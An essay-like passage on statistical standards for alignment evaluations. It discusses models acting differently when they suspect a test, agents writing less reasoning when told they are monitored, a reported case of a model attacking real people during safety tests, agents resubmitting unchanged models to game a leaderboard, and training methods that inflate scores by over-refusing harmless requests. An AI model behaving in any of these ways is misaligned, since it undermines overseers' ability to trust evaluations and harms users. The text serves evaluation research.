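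A statistician would naturally vary at random whether the model believes it is being tested, then compare the results. peralice did something close to this by adding one line to the start of a honeypot prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the Fable 5.2 result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2. However, the result comes from a single environment, and the added line is much more obvious than the clues in a realistic test.

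In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, compared agents in safety tests with agents making similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about a test's purpose.

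These results are compatible. A model that correctly identifies a honeypot as a test of cheating may cheat less, while one that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning. A null result could mean either that the belief doesn't affect behaviour or that the model already suspected a test in nearly every run, so the added sentence gave it no new information. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they measure suspicion in both groups. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model's behaviour look better, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse.

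Researchers can try to change a model's belief that it is being tested without changing the prompt. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity and suppressed them to see what changed. If failures increase, the model may behave worse in use than it did in the test. But researchers can suppress only the signs they have found, and doing so may also disturb other behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its case that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

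Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of behaviour in tests and in real use doesn't require fooling the model, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two. The comparison works for common decisions but is much weaker for rare ones, because the developer would have to wait for real harm to happen before counting it. Observation can also affect behaviour in real use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

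When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour. Good behaviour is ambiguous because it could come from training or from noticing the test, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement in newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's tests. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's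 reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that can mistake real people for part of a test can make the same mistake after release.

In a comparison of methods A and B, some of the distortion from models recognizing the test cancels out if both models start from the same base and recognize the test equally often. But method A may have taught its model to spot tests as a side effect of rewarding good behaviour in them. A lower failure rate for A would then partly reflect that skill.

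## A combined standard for alignment claims, worked through on one comparison

No single test of A against B avoids every error described so far, but most of these errors have known remedies that can be combined into one procedure. Most of the steps that limit what a team may conclude come from statistics, while most of those that produce better methods and let other people test them come from machine learning.

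### The protocol

1. State the estimand: the prompts, the judges, the versions of A and B, and how refusals count. Statisticians ask for this, and it costs a few hours of argument. A team with little money can restrict the question to one group of users.
2. State the identifying assumptions, for example that the raters resemble the users. This also comes from statistics and costs almost nothing. If the list gets long, keep the assumptions whose failure would change the winner.
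3. Explore freely on open data, and count the variants. This is how machine learning researchers find methods. It costs computing time, and it is the first place to save, because a smaller search also leaves less luck to correct for.
4. Register one confirmatory comparison, on prompts that nobody has used yet. The practice comes from medical statistics and costs a dated document and a fresh set of prompts. The team can do without reviewers for the plan, but not without the date.
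5. Tune both methods equally and train each several times. Repetition is a basic rule of experimental statistics, and with a large model it is the most expensive step. A team that can afford only one run per method should claim only that one model beats the other.
6. Calibrate the judge on human labels. LLM judges come from machine learning and the correction from survey statistics. The cost is people's time, so a team with few labels should spend them on the confirmatory comparison and explore without them.
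7. Report intervals that include the variation between training runs. This is a statistician's habit, and free software such as Chandrahas's evalci does much of the arithmetic, so there is nothing to save by dropping it.
8. Work out how wrong each assumption would have to be to reverse the result. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. It takes an afternoon, or less if the team covers only the most doubtful assumption.
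9. Release the code, the trained models and the result for every prompt, as machine learning researchers do at their best. This is cheap unless the prompts are private, in which case the team can withhold the text and still publish the scores.
10. Have another group repeat the comparison. Shared code, again from machine learning, makes this practical, and the cost falls on somebody else. For a modest claim it can wait.

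Steps 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8 take time but little money, so a small budget is no reason to skip them. When money runs short, researchers should cut exploration first, then outside replication, then repeated training, and human labels last. They should keep human labels longest because a biased judge can make the claim wrong without leaving any trace in the results, while a missing training run makes the claim narrower and is visible to readers.

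### Planning a comparison of A and B

Suppose a team wants to know which of two methods its users prefer, on prompts drawn from last month's log, and considers a true win rate of 53% large enough to matter. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from 50%, it needs about 2,200 prompts with one human comparison each. With an LLM judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, the expected win rate would fall to 51.8%, and the team would need about 6,000 verdicts.

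Six thousand verdicts from the judge probably cost less than 2,200 human labels, but they give a reliable comparison only if the judge errs equally in both directions. If it agrees with people 81.8% of the time when they prefer A and 78.2% when they prefer B, it will give A a win rate of 51.8% even when the two methods are equally good. To measure the judge's bias to within 1.8 points, the team would need about 2,400 human labels, which is more than it would need to compare A and B directly. For a lead this small, combining 20,000 of the judge's verdicts with about 1,450 human labels would give the same precision as 2,200 human labels alone, saving about a third of the human work.

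So far the plan compares two trained models. Suppose luck in training moves each method's result with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5}+\frac{2^2}{5}}\approx1.3\text{ points}$$

and that is before any error from the prompts. Spreading 2,200 comparisons over five pairs of models adds 1.1 points of its own, for a total of about 1.7. The original 2,200 left no room for luck in training, so a team that wants to make a claim about the methods has to buy more of something. The table assumes, for illustration, that a training run costs $50 and a human comparison $2.

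| Runs per method | Human comparisons | Cost | Chance of detecting a true 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | $4,500 | 80%, but only for these two models |
| 5 | 2,200 | $4,900 | About 30% |
| 14 | 6,000 | $13,400 | 80% |
| 30 | 3,100 | $9,200 | 80% |

At these prices, training 60 models is cheaper than collecting 2,900 more labels. If a run cost $1,000, the plan with 14 runs would be cheaper. A team with only $5,000 can still choose five runs, provided it states in the registered plan that a lead must be about 6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

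The sensitivity analysis can be just as concrete. If the raters include no one from a group that makes up 20% of users, a measured 53% preference for A becomes a tie across all users when that group prefers A only 38% of the time. Whether that is plausible depends on the group, and readers who know the users may judge it better than the team can.

### A real claim: automated alignment researchers

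Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) claim in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents can invent training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. Chen was a fellow in a program run by Anthropic, where Kirchner works. Another version reports the same experiments under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

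For each of ten failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. Many of the methods were forms of preference learning. On power seeking, for instance, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed:

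$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The agents maximized the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

| Step | Met? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimand | Mostly | Defined each failure as a specific behavior and gave a formula for the score, but for benchmark questions and not for users |
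| 2. Assumptions | Partly | Called the benchmarks proxies for behavior in use, and inspected about 25 questions and 25 responses for each |
| 3. Exploration | Yes | Generated 1,601 methods, with a shared leaderboard and a monitor for cheating |
| 4. Registration | Partly | Froze a description of each method before scoring it, but described no registered plan for the final test |
| 5. Training runs | Partly | Trained each human idea three times, and tried each winning automated method on one larger model |
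| 6. Judge | Barely | Had one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, conduct and grade the final audit, and reported no human labels for it |
| 7. Intervals | Partly | Gave 95% intervals for many results, mostly without variation between training runs |
| 8. Sensitivity | Mostly | Repeated the search with single benchmarks and with parts of the system removed |
| 9. Release | Mostly | Linked to the code and benchmarks |
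| 10. Replication | Not yet | Reported none by another group |

The general claim is well supported. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Each failure had its own search and its own hidden benchmark, so these count as ten repetitions. Ten successes out of ten would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. However, the untrained model is easy to beat, and some hidden benchmarks were very similar to the visible ones. For power seeking, for example, the hidden test used new games from the same collection as the visible one.

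There is less evidence about any one method. Chen and colleagues mention using three random seeds only for the human ideas. Of the improvements available to them, training each of the ten winners five more times would have taken the least extra compute, adding 50 runs (about 3%) to a search of about 1,600.

The researchers were unusually careful about selection. For each failure, they took the leading methods, picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark, and then stopped treating that benchmark as an independent test. For the final test they used Petri, whose scores had played no part in selecting the ten methods. In Petri, one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior, and a judge rates the worst moment of the conversation from 1 to 10.

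For some failures, that test gives a different result from the benchmarks. On deception, the search closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the winning method lowered the Petri score only from 7.5 to 5.7. If 1 is a perfect score, that closes 28% of the gap. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes 86% of the gap, compared with 79% on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also audited a method from the middle of the deception leaderboard and found it about as good as the winner, at 5.4. The search's later gains on deception may therefore have improved only the benchmark scores. These audits still depend on a single judge model from the same company as the agents, and a few hundred human ratings would show whether its scores are reliable enough to support these conclusions.

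Their experiment with single benchmarks is the best reason to state the estimand broadly. Agents that saw only one prompt injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. For jailbreaks, three teams each optimized a different benchmark, and each winner's average change on its held-out tests was close to zero. Some methods raised the score simply by making the model refuse more. One left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

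A combined score can still hide large differences between benchmarks. The best method for reducing sycophancy has a combined score of 26%. It closed 68% of the gap on feedback about users' work and 33% on personal conflicts, which implies less than 10% on factual answers, the remaining benchmark. Someone who cares about factual accuracy would find this method much less useful than someone who wants honest feedback.

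### Two comparisons that need more care

The claim that has drawn the most attention compares the agents with people. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven.

The agents had about 150 attempts at each failure and the researchers about four. If human and automated ideas came from the same distribution of quality, the best of 150 would beat the best of four 97% of the time, and would win on all seven failures about 83% of the time. So we would expect this result even if the average automated idea were no better than the average human one. Unlike the researchers, the agents could also learn from their scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude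 only that agents can supply promising methods at a scale people can't match. The evidence supports that conclusion, especially since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

Anthropic is less careful in its public summary, where it reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. These figures appear to match a chart in which Chen and colleagues compare the average of the best automated ideas with the average human idea. A fair comparison would either use the average automated idea or give the human researchers 150 attempts.

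Luck adds to the agents' advantage. Suppose 150 equally good methods each close half the gap from a starting score of 50%, on three benchmarks of 200 questions. The best would look about 9 points better than it is, or somewhat less because all the methods answer the same questions. An error of that size matters for a score of 26% but hardly for one of 82%. Of the 39 methods that the monitor flagged for cheating, 26 were unchanged models that agents resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

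The other doubtful comparison is between the model's capabilities with and without the safety training. Anthropic's summary says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", while the paper's abstract says "largely preserving". A method failed the capability check only if its 95% interval on at least one of three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

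Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues report that each drop lies within its confidence interval. But the confidence intervals of two scores can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. With 200 prompts and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error for a difference is about 10 points, and it is smaller if the analysis compares the scores prompt by prompt. Some of these drops would probably be significant in an ordinary test, and a drop in all ten methods is very hard to explain by chance. The training almost certainly made the models worse at following instructions.

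Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that their check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Drug researchers who want to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one reverse the burden of proof by naming the largest loss they would accept and requiring an interval that excludes it. To exclude a 5-point drop with 80% power, a team would need about 1,600 prompts, or about 800 if pairing gives a correlation of 0.5. That would be manageable for ten final models but not for 1,601 candidates.

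### How much evidence a claim needs

The protocol would be a poor filter if every new idea had to pass all of it. The right amount of evidence depends on how people will use the claim and how bad the consequences would be for them if it were wrong.

| Claim | Likely use | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| "This idea looks promising" | Another team spends a week on it | 1, 3 and 9, with the number of variants tried |
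| "Method A is better than method B" | Others adopt A and use it as a baseline | 1 to 9, with replication afterwards |
| "This model is safe enough to release" | Many people use it | All ten, with outside replication before release |

One experiment by Chen and colleagues belongs in the first row. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early, partly trained version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 optimized the Petri score itself, so no untouched test remained. The result is an exciting reason to try the approach again, but it would be far too weak to justify replacing a company's usual alignment training. Chen and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

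Their main experiments fall between the first two rows. They would meet nearly all of the second row's requirements if they included repeated training, a human check of the judge and a stricter capability test.

A researcher who finds no significant difference between A and B can leave the question open, but a company has to either release the model or hold it back. If a test is too small to detect a serious increase in failures, finding no significant increase should not count in favor of release.

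### Who could enforce the standard

A team gains little from registering a plan if its rivals publish faster without one, so somebody else has to ask for it, and journals could do so. A group of researchers has been preparing a peer-reviewed alignment journal that will pay its reviewers and publish their guide to each paper's intended readers and caveats. Reviewers could use the guide to note that a result concerns two trained models rather than two methods. But the journal will begin with theory, so at first it will do little for claims about A and B. Its organizers don't yet plan to publish replications of experiments, and one of them gave low priority to accepting papers based on their design, since foundational work seems less prone to publication bias.

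The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published more relevant guidance in February 2026, in a statistical guide summarized in *New Report*. NIST asks evaluators to say whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gets the same 150 of 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of 6 points. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

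The guide also recommends mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as the Bradley-Terry model estimates the strengths of opponents. In a test with 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a separate NIST draft for voluntary use, covers the design of tests.

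NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the EU that includes the US, the UK and Japan, advises outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define what they are measuring in advance, check that a test has enough questions, and validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. These are steps 1, 6 and part of 4. However, the document excludes the interpretation of results and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), which is what most alignment claims are about. NAAIMES also points to a stronger requirement in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

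The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on the statistics of evaluations. Its *Science of Evaluations* page lists a framework for assessing LLM judges while answering the main research question, and a method for analyzing results in groups. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI also found that many of the field's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

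Guidance can't stop a team from testing 20 variants and reporting only one, but a referee with secret data can make this harder. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a voluntary program in which NIST runs models on data their developers haven't seen. The program is a common task with a government referee, but it starts with image analysis, where it is easier to agree on the right answers than in alignment.

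Independent evaluators working inside an AI company could see abandoned runs, which journals cannot. With access to training records, they could confirm that the company wrote its plan before the test and reported every run. Without these checks, registration is hard to trust when experiments take place on private computers. The arrangement would work best if companies agreed in advance to let evaluators publish the number of unreported runs, which reveals very little about how a model works.

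### Objections to the standard

For a small model, the standard adds only a short delay. If each human comparison takes two minutes, 2,200 of them take about 73 hours, or one working day for ten people. Retraining a model five times with one of Chen and colleagues' methods takes two and a half hours on one GPU. For a frontier model, repeated training could take months and cost more than any plausible benefit, so the company should test one model thoroughly and make no claim about the method. Researchers in a fast-moving field will still object to the delay. Their objection is strongest for exploratory work, which is why that work needs only three steps.

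Precise numbers may also give false confidence. A result of 53%, with an interval from 50.9% to 55.1%, looks authoritative even if the raters were nothing like the users. Leaving out the interval would make this worse, because readers would see only the 53%. Printing the main sensitivity result next to the interval helps more. For example, a team could report that the lead disappears if an omitted fifth of users prefers A only 38% of the time. A team can't quantify some errors, such as a failure nobody thought to test for, and can only say so.

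A ten-step protocol encourages box-ticking, and a "yes" on the NeurIPS checklist can easily mean very little. The capability check above used confidence intervals and still let a 12-point loss through. Reviewers can ask for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers: the smallest difference the test could detect, the number of variants tried, and the judge's measured agreement with people. A team can still report these numbers without thinking about them, but a reader can then see when the smallest detectable loss is 12 points.

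The hardest objection to answer is that the standard favors rich laboratories. The AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A university group can't train a frontier model even twice, but it can make a narrower claim with full rigor. Some of the costs are also falling. The institute has released optstop, a free tool that stops a test once its estimates are precise enough and directs computing time to where uncertainty remains. Stopping for precision is much safer than stopping as soon as a result is significant, because stopping at significance would bring back the problem of selection.

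Human labels are likely to remain expensive even as AI agents make exploration cheap, so public money would do the most good if spent on labels. A funder could pay for a few thousand fresh comparisons a year and give them to teams that had registered a plan, regardless of the teams' budgets. Rich laboratories could still explore more, but they would have no advantage in the confirmatory test, where every team's method would face the same prompts and raters.
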